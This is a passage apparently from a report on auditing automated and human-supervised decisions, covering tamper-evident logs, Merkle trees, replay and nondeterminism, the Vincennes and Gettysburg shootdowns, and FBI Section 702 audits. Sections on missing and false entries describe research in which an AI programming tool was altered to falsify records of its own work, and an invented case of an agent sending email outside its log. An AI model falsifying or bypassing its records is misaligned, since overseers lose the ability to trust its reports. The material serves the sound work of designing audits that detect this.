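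The comparison covered ten decisions and six questions that an auditor might ask. An auditor could answer all six from the artifact, but only two from the admission log: whether the system admitted the request, and why it rejected an option. An auditor could not tell from the log which option the system used, what else it considered, whether an acceptable alternative existed, or whether someone could reproduce the decision from the record.

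Chernov chose the questions, and no auditors took part. The four that could not be answered from the admission log all concern alternatives or repeating the choice, which the artifact is designed to record. Software that only receives one proposal has no alternatives to log. The score of six against two therefore describes the two formats more than it measures how well auditors would work with them.

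The prototype also got full marks with an incomplete record. It saved nothing about the circumstances at the time of the decision, and it kept the request's identifier but not the request's contents. Recalculating the decision succeeded in all ten cases, but the calculation started from the recorded rule results and rankings. In the boat example, this would be like confirming that 0.87 is more than 0.80, which does not show that the model was right to give 0.87, or even that it gave that score.

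The experiment still supports recording the rejected options, since nobody can recover them from a log that contains only the final choice. But a station could answer all six of Chernov's questions without knowing what the operator saw or who had authority to approve the interception.

### Hash chains

A log is tamper-evident if a reviewer can detect later changes or deletions. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

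In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Seck gives the rule, which in slightly simplified form is:

h(i) = SHA-256( h(i − 1) followed by entry i )

The chain begins with a fixed value, h(0). In a toy version with small numbers, h(0) is 0, and each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the new entry and dividing by 997. The entries are 87 for the score, 2104 for the approval at 21:04 and 2105 for the order to the patrol at 21:05.

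| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if the score becomes 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 87 | 92 |
| Approval at 21:04 | 813 | 968 |
| Order at 21:05 | 389 | 209 |

Suppose someone at the station later raises the score to 0.92 to make the interception look better justified. A checking program calculates 92 for the first entry, finds 87 in the log and reports a mismatch. If the forger replaces the 87 as well, the program finds the mismatch at the approval instead. Seck's software reports the first link that fails, so the reviewer knows where to start looking.

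The forger can avoid detection by recalculating every later fingerprint, because 92, 968 and 209 form a valid chain. Deleting the order to the patrol is even easier, because 87 and 813 also form a valid chain. The check detects these changes only if someone outside the station holds the original final fingerprint, 389.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening genetic engineering work by AI agents, acknowledges this limit in its own log. The same administrators control the log and the program that checks it, so they could delete its latest entries or rewrite it from any point. The remedy is for a second party to keep a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. The coastal station could send both to an inspector every hour. The inspector would learn almost nothing about the boats, because nobody can turn a hash back into the entry.

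The newest entries would stay exposed until the next delivery. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) reports tests in which up to several hundred entries at a time were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint. An hour between deliveries may be too long for a station where someone could realise within minutes that an interception had gone wrong.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, a reviewer must recalculate the chain from that entry to the end. This is slow in a long log, and the reviewer needs to see all the later entries, including those about other boats. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains.

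Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The software combines the hashes of A and B into one hash, and those of C and D into another. It then combines these two into the root and sends the root to the inspector. To prove later that C is in the log, the station provides C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The inspector hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and checks whether the final hash matches the root.

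This proof needs two hashes for a log of four entries and one more each time the log doubles. A log of a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, which at 32 bytes each take up 640 bytes, about as much as a hundred words of text. The fishing crew's lawyer could check the entry about their boat without seeing entries about any other vessel.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) proposed a tree of this kind for cases where nobody trusts the computer that keeps the log. Auditors regularly require the computer to prove that particular entries are still there and that the log is consistent with its earlier state. The tree handled more than 1,750 new events a second. Crosby and Wallach note that it protects only what the computer logged before it was compromised.

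Web browsers already rely on similar logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), from the internet standards body IETF, describes public logs of the certificates that prove a website's identity. Anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later ask for proof that the certificate is in the log. If no proof can be provided, that is evidence of a fault in the log. The coastal station could similarly give operators a signed receipt for every decision. If the record of the operator's rejection later disappeared, the receipt would show that it had existed.

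### Missing entries and false ones

Neither method can reveal an event that was never logged. Shaw studied this problem in software that decides whether AI agents may carry out actions. The software adds each decision to a hash chain before it answers. Shaw crashed, froze or slowed its database and other components in 13 ways, over 70 runs and almost 156,000 requests. Every answer a client received had a log entry.

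Shaw then changed one setting, so that the database confirmed entries before they were on disk, and crashed it again. Across five runs, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed its check. Shaw found the loss only because the test clients had kept their own lists of the decisions. The tests show that a log can lose entries and still look complete. They are weaker evidence that the normal setting never loses entries, because they all ran on one laptop and none involved a power cut.

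If a system must write an entry before it acts, its designers have to decide what happens when the log fails. Shaw's software can refuse the action, or it can let the action go ahead and leave a marker showing that a decision is missing. A coastal station should probably not stop its operator from calling a fast-moving boat by radio because a disk is full. It could allow the call with a marker, but require a handwritten, countersigned record before any use of force.

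A log can also contain decisions that had no effect. In Shaw's main tests, the software recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. The entry "approved 21:04" likewise does not prove that the patrol crew received the order, so the outcome field needs a source other than the approval.

False entries are harder to deal with, because a hash chain protects them just as it protects true ones. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered an AI programming tool so that it kept false records of its own work. In 14 runs the tool left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs. Similarly, if the clock at the coastal station ran seven minutes slow, the log would contain wrong times and the hash chain would protect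 them.

Records can have gaps even without tampering. Dai and colleagues also ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used programming tool. In 19 of 28 runs with one AI model, the tool's records lacked actions that the model had requested. The tool had rejected replies that contained several actions, or an action it could not accept, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Across five tools, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

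Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to judge records, some of which the researchers had changed in one place. Three people read each record, and by majority vote they identified 37 per cent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the originals. One AI model identified 49 per cent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another identified 85 per cent but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the originals.

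### Comparing the log with an independent record

Financial auditors ask both whether every recorded event happened and whether every event was recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies both questions to AI agents, using an invented case in which an agent at a firm resembling a law firm emails documents to people outside it. The agent's log is signed and passes its hash check, but it shows only three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway, which other staff run, shows four.

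The comparison shows a gap but not its cause. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore does not decide whether this email broke the firm's rules until another record shows who sent it. If a log has lost entries, the lack of a recorded approval does not prove that nobody gave one.

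Zhao also proves that the agent's log alone could never establish that every email had permission. In one month, the agent might send only the emails in its log, all with permission. In another, it might send the same emails plus one without permission, which it leaves out of the log. The two logs would be identical, so no check that uses only the log could tell the months apart, however good its signatures are. One proven violation refutes the claim that every email had permission, but supporting the claim requires a record that would have shown any violation.

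The patrol service's logbook is the natural record to compare with the coastal station's log. If the station lists 41 interceptions in June and the patrol lists 43, at least two are missing from the station's log. Equal totals would not show that the log is accurate, because one missing interception and one invented one cancel out. The reviewer has to match the interceptions individually, by time and position, and look for unmatched entries in both logs.

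The patrol's logbook does not record alerts that the operator rejected, since no boat went out. For these, the reviewer could check that the number of scores in the station's log matches the radar team's count of tracks sent to the model. The telephone system's call list could confirm that the operator rang a colleague, but not what the colleague said about fishing crews.

Dai and colleagues tested this approach by keeping a second record outside the programming tool. It covered everything that passed between the tool and the AI model, as well as the programs that ran. A program then checked each record against the other. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 unaltered records. Giving the second record to AI readers hardly changed how often they identified the fault that the tool had been working on, so the benefit came from the systematic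 comparison.

Few systems support such a check. None of the 16 frameworks for AI agents that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. Comparing two records is also less useful if they come from the same source. If one contractor runs the radar, the model and the log, a fault or a dishonest employee could affect all three without making the counts disagree.

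### Speed and storage

Saving every decision before acting on it slows a system down. In Shaw's tests, saving took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision when the system was not busy. One customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with almost every answer arriving within half a second. At that rate, logging one entry for each of the three million faces that London police scanned in 2025 would take about 14 hours. The delay would hardly matter in most human-supervised systems, since an operator takes far longer to read an alert.

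The storage needed depends on what the station keeps. If it has 360 alerts a day and each record takes 25 megabytes, mostly for screenshots and a short video, it would need 9 gigabytes a day, or about 3.3 terabytes a year, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Keeping all the footage from ten cameras, at half a megabyte a second each, would take another 158 terabytes or so a year, but a reviewer would want that footage if a dangerous boat had passed without an alert.

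The EU's AI Act generally requires organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but a pattern of errors can take much longer to appear. Longer storage, like the six years of records used in the Detroit audit, also means keeping information about many people who did nothing wrong.

### Secrecy and surveillance

A complete log is valuable to an attacker. It would show smugglers which routes produced scores below 0.80 and where glare blinds the cameras, and it might identify the informant behind a tip. Designers have tried several ways to reduce the danger:

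- *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of a log and allows its owner to disclose one event at a time.
- *Mandato* (2026) stores only the hash of a sensitive value. Someone who has the value can later prove that it is the one in the record.
- *PerceptFence* (2026), designed for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, logs the decisions about what the assistant may see, but not the text on the screen.

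Leaving the text out of the log protects people best, but a reviewer of the boat decision could not then tell what the operator saw. Encrypting the text keeps that evidence, as long as nobody loses the key. An inspector could hold a copy of the key so the station cannot block a review by withholding its own.

Storing hashes also lets the station delete personal data without breaking the chain. If the chain covers only the hash of a photograph, the station can delete the photograph and the remaining entries will still pass their check. The reviewer will know that a photograph existed, but not what was in it. Short values can sometimes be worked out from their hashes. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match, unless the software adds a secret random number to each date before hashing it.

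The log also records what the operator does. The times in the boat's record show that the operator looked at the camera image for six seconds, which a reviewer needs to know. A manager could use the same data to rank staff by speed. Operators who expect this may leave images open to appear thorough, or stop typing doubts that someone could later hold against them, which would make the log less reliable as evidence. The station could reduce this risk by letting reviewers see the detailed timings but excluding those timings from routine performance assessments.

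The people under observation usually have no say in what is logged. To investigate missed threats, the station would have to keep records of the movements of every fishing boat in the area, most of which will never trigger an alert. A compromise is to keep full records of alerts and of a small random sample of other boats, and only a count of the rest. With that count, an auditor can still calculate how often the system raises false alerts. The sample gives some indication of how many threats the system misses, but if real threats are rare, the sample may contain none.

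## Reconstructing a decision after the event

A reviewer with a complete and unaltered record of the boat decision can begin to reconstruct what happened that evening. This involves replaying the model, recovering what the operator saw, and inferring what the operator understood. Each task needs different evidence, and a reviewer who succeeds at one may still fail at the others.

A replay runs the same model on the same stored inputs to see whether it gives the same output. For the boat, the reviewer needs a working copy of model 3.2, the inputs exactly as the model received them, and the settings and software the model ran with. If the replay gives 0.87, the reviewer has good evidence that the recorded score is genuine.

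The best evidence of what the operator saw is a picture or video of the screen. Without one, the reviewer has to rebuild the display from the stored data, the display program and a list of the windows that were open.

No instrument records what the operator understood, so the reviewer has to infer it from what the operator said, typed and did. Opening the camera image for six seconds gave the operator a chance to notice the glare. A remark to a colleague at 21:03 that the image looked washed out would be much stronger evidence that the operator did notice it. Anything the operator said before the patrol boarded the boat at 21:40 is stronger evidence than a later statement, because after the boarding the operator knew it was a fishing vessel.

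### Why a replay can give a different answer

A replay fails most obviously when the model has changed. Suppose the supplier has replaced model 3.2 with 3.3 and kept no copy of the old one. The reviewer can run the stored inputs through 3.3 and might get 0.74, but that result would not show what 3.2 computed on the evening of the interception.

Databases and outside services cause similar trouble. A replay that queries the vessel register again may get an entry that has been corrected since the decision. If the station bought its weather data from a company that has closed, the replay may not run. The remedy for both is to store the data the station received and feed it back to the model. The reviewer can then test the model but cannot check whether the weather data was right.

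The same model can give different outputs for the same inputs, which engineers call nondeterminism. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a simple example. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by 20 zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts the large number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. When the researchers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

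A language model's answer to one user's question can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server usually handles requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Many engineers had attributed varying answers to the chips, which split a calculation among processors that may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this was not the main cause in language models. Repeating one large calculation 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result each time.

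To measure the effect, the researchers sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). In theory, the answers should have been identical, but the model produced 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed.

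A reviewer who reran one of those requests once, with the same model and question, would have had at most about an 8 per cent chance of getting the original text back. To repeat the calculation exactly, the reviewer would also have had to recreate the server's load.

The remedy was to rewrite the main calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the remedy and 42 with an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a version of the remedy for SGLang, a program that runs language models. The remedy deals with variation caused by server load, but a different chip or software version may still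 change the result, so a station that wants exact replays has to keep track of both.

Replaying a model that scores boats would probably change the score only slightly, for example from 0.87 to 0.8700002, which would matter only if the score were almost exactly at the threshold. The reviewer should decide beforehand how large a difference to accept and compare the scores rather than their hashes, which would not match even if the scores were nearly equal.

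Generated text is harder to reproduce, because one different word can change everything after it. If a language model summarised the tip about smugglers for the operator, one run might mention the informant's doubts and another might omit them. The station therefore has to store the summary the operator received, since it may be impossible to generate again.

A failed replay is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the reviewer has ruled out these ordinary causes. A successful replay shows only that the model gives 0.87 for those inputs, so it would not reveal that the radar track belonged to another boat.

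### Changing the transponder field

In a counterfactual replay, the reviewer changes one input and runs the model again. In the two-feature model of the boat, changing the transponder field to "signal received" lowers the score to 0.50 and removes the alert, so the alert depended on the missing signal. Because the reviewer tests the model directly, the result doesn't depend on whether the explanation on the operator's screen was faithful.

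The reviewer has to replay the unchanged inputs first. If they now give 0.74 because the software has changed, a drop to 0.50 shows how the new software treats the transponder, which may not be how the old software did.

Changing a single field is a good test of how much the model relies on it. To estimate what would have happened if the crew had switched the transponder on, however, the reviewer must also fill in the other information that would have been available. The transponder would have broadcast the boat's identity along with its position, and the station could have used the identity to find out that it was a fishing vessel.

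None of this shows why the operator approved the interception. If the transponder had been working, there would have been no alert and nothing for the operator to approve. When the alert appeared, the operator may have relied on the missing signal, the smuggling tip or a habit of approving everything.

The reviewer cannot retest the operator under the original conditions, because someone who knows that the boat was harmless is likely to remember having had doubts, or to think that the danger signs were weaker than they seemed at the time (an effect of hindsight). The station could instead show the alert to other operators, removing the line about the transponder for half of them. If 18 out of 20 approve the full version and only 8 out of 20 approve the shortened one, the line clearly influences operators in general, but this operator could still have been one of those who would have approved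 without it.

A short statement from the operator, recorded before the outcome is known, would be a better source. In the boat case, almost 36 minutes passed between the approval and the boarding, enough time to dictate two or three sentences. The statement could still be incomplete or self-serving.

### The *Vincennes*: recordings and memories

A 1988 US Navy investigation allows an unusually detailed comparison between recorded data and what operators remembered. On 3 July that year, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter.

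The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and displayed information about them, but the crew had to work out what kind each one was, and the captain decided whether to fire. The system also recorded radar data and many of the crew's button presses on tape. A naval laboratory in Virginia found almost all the data readable. Fogarty (1988), the investigating officer, compared it with the crew's testimony in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*.

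| | Ship's recordings | Crew's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit | Several people remembered a descent. One remembered 7,800 feet at a range of 10 nautical miles, where the tapes give 12,950 |
| Transponder code | Only Mode III, code 6760 | Several remembered Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Some remembered a Mode III code of 6675 |
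| Speed | 385 knots when the first missile left the ship | 445 knots, in a report that the ship sent later that day |

Mode II is for military aircraft, but both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III, so the Mode III code alone could not prove that the aircraft was an airliner. However, the data did not support the claim that it was transmitting the F-14 code.

A radar fault could not easily explain the difference in altitude. The aircraft's transponder also reported a steady climb, reaching 12,900 feet three seconds before impact, and witnesses on another ship, USS *Sides*, confirmed that it was climbing. In recordings of the radio warnings to the aircraft, the *Vincennes* crew themselves gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. According to Fogarty, the captain received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, roughly 20 seconds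 before he turned the firing key.

The tapes also helped explain some of the false memories. An air controller remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six nautical miles. The aircraft passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. The controller had probably remembered a real number and attached it to the wrong moment.

The button presses probably explain the F-14 code. An operator selected the aircraft on the console as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device that read transponder codes did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it kept picking up signals from the area around the airport. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft sent the code or confirm that it came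 from one on the ground. *The Fog of War*, a later account from the Naval History and Heritage Command, states more definitely that the operator confused the airliner with a plane on the ground.

The historical office also describes a check that failed. An officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published timetable, and the sailor reported that there was none. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late (by 27 minutes, according to Fogarty). A reviewer who found only the timetable in the file might conclude that the crew knew about the flight, even though the sailor had looked for it and missed it.

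### What the tapes could not settle

The investigators could reconstruct what many operators had on their consoles, but they could not extract the display data for the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, who directed the fight against the gunboats. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. The correct altitude was in the computer and on smaller displays nearby, but he relied on other people to report it to him.

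They told him over internal voice circuits, but Fogarty's list of the circuits the ship recorded omits the two on which operators discussed the F-14 and its altitude. This gap left the most important contradiction unresolved. The tactical information coordinator, who kept announcing the aircraft's range and altitude, remembered warning that it was descending. Fogarty suggests that he may have misread the range as the altitude, or called out only the range, which was falling, while listeners took the numbers for altitudes. A recording of the circuit could probably have shown which explanation was right.

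General Crist, the regional commander who endorsed the report, preferred a psychological explanation, which the Navy's medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment". Under stress, people may reject information that conflicts with what they expect and notice whatever seems to confirm it. This is plausible, since the coordinator was already convinced the aircraft was an F-14. But it does not exclude the other explanations, because someone who expects an attack may also be more likely to misread a number.

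Three other people supported the report of a descent. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that it was unclear whether they had reached this conclusion independently. If all three had heard the coordinator on the same circuit, their testimony would add little to his.

Even with a recording of every word, the investigators would have had to judge how much the false report influenced the captain. He testified that it was one piece of information among many, along with the aircraft's approach and its failure to answer warnings. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, and that nobody could be certain of its effect. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the combat system's data. They had the same tapes and testimony but disagreed about what the captain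 had been thinking.

### The *Gettysburg*: faulty equipment and a missing order

In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 jet over the Red Sea, during attacks by the Houthi movement in Yemen. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed another jet. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe it in detail.

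People on the *Vincennes* misread or misreported accurate data. On the *Gettysburg*, however, the system that should have identified the jets as friendly had failed repeatedly, at times showing out-of-date information. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been down for about three hours earlier that evening. TWZ reports that the people on duty did not know the recognition system was not working, and Air Force Times reports that they believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. An aircraft without a "friendly" label would therefore have looked more suspicious to them than it should have.

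A replay with the same faulty inputs would probably reproduce the missing label, but it would not show whether anyone knew about the fault. For that, a reviewer needs maintenance reports, messages about the failures and testimony about who received them. The replay's result also depends on the software version. The Navy told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting problems in Aegis, including a fleet-wide problem with recognising friendly aircraft. A replay on the corrected software might identify the jets properly and so misrepresent what the crew had seen.

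The accounts of the investigation do not give the ship's recorded data moment by moment, so they do not allow the comparison that is possible for the *Vincennes*. The Navy's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), is even less informative. It attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not challenge the error strongly enough. It leaves out the equipment failures, so someone who read only the summary would think the causes were entirely human.

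The *Gettysburg* case also shows how hard it can be to explain why someone did not act. After the firing began, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain, an officer supervising operations, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ writes that people either ignored calls to cease fire or did not hear them. Ignoring a call is a much more serious failure than missing it, but the times establish only the delay, and a recording of the radio channel cannot show which happened.

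The two sets of investigators also differed in what they expected a captain to know. Fogarty found that the captain of the *Vincennes* had acted prudently, given the information "available to and used by" him and the little time he had. The *Gettysburg* investigators judged that ship's captain against the "totality of information available" and found the decision to fire wrong. The choice of test would also affect a review of the boat case, where the warning about glare was on the operator's screen for two seconds. The warning counts against the operator if the reviewer considers everything that was available, but under the narrower test it matters only if the operator noticed it.

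## Retrospective audit and the conditions it depends on

A retrospective audit is a planned examination of past decisions against a stated standard, whether or not anyone has reported harm. In an incident investigation, investigators start from one known event and look for its cause, as the Navy did after the crews of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* shot down the wrong aircraft. In live monitoring, a supervisor watches operators at work and may be able to stop a bad decision, but has only seconds or minutes to judge it. At the coastal station, auditors might examine 300 of last year's alerts, most of which nobody remembers. They could then estimate how often operators decide wrongly, which an investigation of a single interception cannot show.

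### From a standard to a remedy

An audit of the station would have six steps:

| Step | What the auditors do | At the coastal station |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | State the rule that each decision must meet | Before deciding on an alert, the operator must open the latest camera image and write down a ground that someone can check |
| Population | Define the decisions that the conclusion will cover | All of last year's alerts, approved or rejected |
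| Sample | Choose some of them at random | 299 alerts, drawn by a computer from the full list |
| Evidence | Collect the records of each decision | The decision record, the patrol's logbook and interviews |
| Finding | Compare each decision with the standard | In 12 cases the operator never opened the image, 9 of them on night shifts |
| Remedy | Correct the cause and any harm, then check that the correction worked | More staff at night, compensation for crews, and a second audit in six months |

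A vague standard such as "the operator must act reasonably" would give the auditors little to test, and two auditors might apply it differently. But even a precise standard can miss the real problem. For example, every operator might open the image as required while the station stops dozens of innocent crews because someone set the threshold too low. The auditors therefore need permission to criticise the standard as well as the operators.

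### How many decisions to check

If a fraction p of all decisions are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain no error is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 299, this is about 0.0495. So if 1 per cent or more of the station's decisions were wrong, the auditors would have less than a 5 per cent chance of drawing 299 without an error. If they do draw such a sample, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the size of an error-free sample gives almost the same limit.

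If the auditors had found one error, they would have needed a sample of 473 to support the same conclusion, or 628 if they had found two. They have to fix the sample size in advance, because the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds if they keep drawing decisions until the result looks good. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995 decisions without an error. The size of the population hardly matters once it is large, so 299 decisions without an error are enough for the original conclusion whether a station has 10,000 alerts or a million.

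The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they notice only half, 299 apparently correct decisions show only that the rate is below 2 per cent. The error rate can also be low overall but high in unusual conditions. If 5 per cent of alerts occur in fog, the sample will contain about 15 of them. Even if all 15 were correct, the error rate in fog could be as high as 18 per cent, so the auditors should draw a separate sample of foggy nights.

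Whether a 1 per cent error rate is acceptable depends on the action. Among the 15,000 targets that the Israeli army reported attacking in Gaza, it would mean 150 wrong ones.

### Errors that nobody complains about

Even a random sample can mislead auditors if it is drawn from the wrong set of decisions. The careful operator in the earlier example approved 875 recommendations, 20 of them wrongly, and rejected 125, including 45 real threats. The error rate is about 2 per cent among the approvals and 36 per cent among the rejections, so auditors who sample only approvals will underestimate the operator's errors and find none of the missed threats.

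Complaints give an even narrower view, because a fishing crew that loses a night's work may complain but a smuggler whom the operator let through will not. If managers review only complaints, operators have a reason to reject more alerts, and managers will not see the threats that get through as a result. If managers review only the threats that got through, operators have a reason to approve more alerts, and managers will not see the harmless boats that are stopped. The audit population should therefore include approvals, rejections and a sample of boats that scored below the threshold, which no operator considered.

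However, the auditors could count the 45 missed threats only if they knew that those boats were threats. A patrol that boards a boat finds out whether it is carrying contraband, but when the operator rejects an alert, usually nobody finds out what was on board. This lack of ground truth is worst for the decisions that complaints also fail to reveal.

The auditors can look for later evidence, such as a customs seizure from the same boat. They can also have a random sample of the rejected boats inspected. If a patrol inspected 25 of the 125, it would find about nine threats on average, and the auditors could estimate the total from that. But the patrol would also stop about 16 harmless crews to produce the estimate. Inspecting the boats when they return to harbour would be less intrusive, although a smuggler might have unloaded by then.

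The remaining option is to judge whether the operator had good grounds, using only what the operator knew. This does not require ground truth, but it is vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Knowing the outcome can also make reviewers harsher. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The anaesthetists rated the care appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

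A reviewer who knows that the boat was a fishing vessel may likewise think that the warning about glare should have been decisive. To hide the outcome from reviewers, someone who takes no part in the judging can prepare files that end at the moment of approval, and mix interceptions that found contraband with those that found only fish. The reviewers write down their judgements first. They then learn what happened, because they need to know about any harm before they can recommend a remedy. This works for routine cases, but a naval officer would already know the outcome of the *Vincennes* case, and an unusually thick file may reveal that something went wrong.

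### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. They inevitably collect messages to and from Americans too. FBI staff can then search the stored data for an American's name, phone number or email address. The FBI tried written reasons, approvals and logs for these searches on a large scale, and auditors measured the results for years, although the search software does not score anyone as a threat.

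The standard requires a search to aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts that make it reasonably likely to find some, and avoid retrieving unnecessary material. Auditors can therefore judge a search by what the searcher knew, without knowing whether it was useful. A search that finds nothing can still meet the standard. According to The Record, only about 38 per cent of searches for Americans returned any Section 702 data in 2024, and 28 per cent in 2025.

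For years, many searches did not. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) lists examples from the Justice Department's audits, including a search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2018, the court that supervises the programme found that the FBI's practices violated the Constitution. It also found that the FBI kept too little record of why staff searched for Americans. The reforms came in stages:

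- **Written reasons.** From 2019, staff had to give a reason before seeing the results, but they could pick one from a menu. The court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, so in late 2021 the FBI required staff to type the reason themselves. Some still found ways to read the results without entering one. Since September 2023, they have had to type it before running the search.
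- **Defaults.** In mid-2021, the FBI changed its software so that searches left out Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. Many staff had been searching the data without meaning to.
- **Prior approval.** Lawyers began approving large batches of searches in 2021, and the deputy director began approving searches for politicians and journalists in 2022. A law of April 2024 extended prior approval to almost every search for an American.
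- **Audit.** The same law required the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days. In practice, its auditors start each week on the searches of the week before.

The number of searches and the error rate both fell:

| Year to November | Estimated searches for Americans | Audited searches that failed the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | – |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
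| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | – |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Less than 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | – |

The 2025 figure comes from an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The 2021 peak was largely due to one investigation of foreign cyberattacks on US infrastructure.

The Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each reform, because so many came within a few years, but some evidence points to particular changes. The court saw the new default as the only apparent explanation for the steep fall in searches in late 2021. Batches had produced tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021, but after lawyers began approving every batch, auditors found only two improper searches in them. Having staff type their reasons probably also helped, by making them think about the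 standard and showing auditors their reasoning. A designer of a threat assessment system could reasonably conclude that a safer default may prevent more errors than another field to fill in.

In the first year under the 2024 law, the auditors examined about 9,089 searches that staff had labelled as concerning Americans. The official total for 2024 is lower because it counts repeated searches for the same term only once and covers a different period. The auditors found that 127 searches, or 1.4 per cent, broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the user had not narrowed the search properly, and 18 because there were too few facts to justify the search. Most of the others lacked prior approval.

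Staff who run searches could benefit from writing down their reasons, because auditors often ask about a search weeks or months later, when the person may have forgotten why they made it. One field office requires written reasons and a lawyer's approval even for searches about foreigners, and its staff told the Inspector General that they appreciated the "top cover".

Several officials worried that the controls had gone too far and that staff were now missing threats. They spoke of "audit fatigue" and said that some colleagues called the penalties "FISA jail". None of the searchers interviewed admitted to being reluctant themselves, and nobody has analysed why searches declined. An audit of the searches staff made cannot show whether they are missing threats, because it leaves out the searches they should have made. The Record's percentages imply about 2,100 searches with results in each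 of the last two years, although the total number of searches rose by almost 1,900, so the extra searches in 2025 seem to have added few results, if any. This is limited evidence, because the percentages are approximate and one missed search could matter more than many that find nothing.

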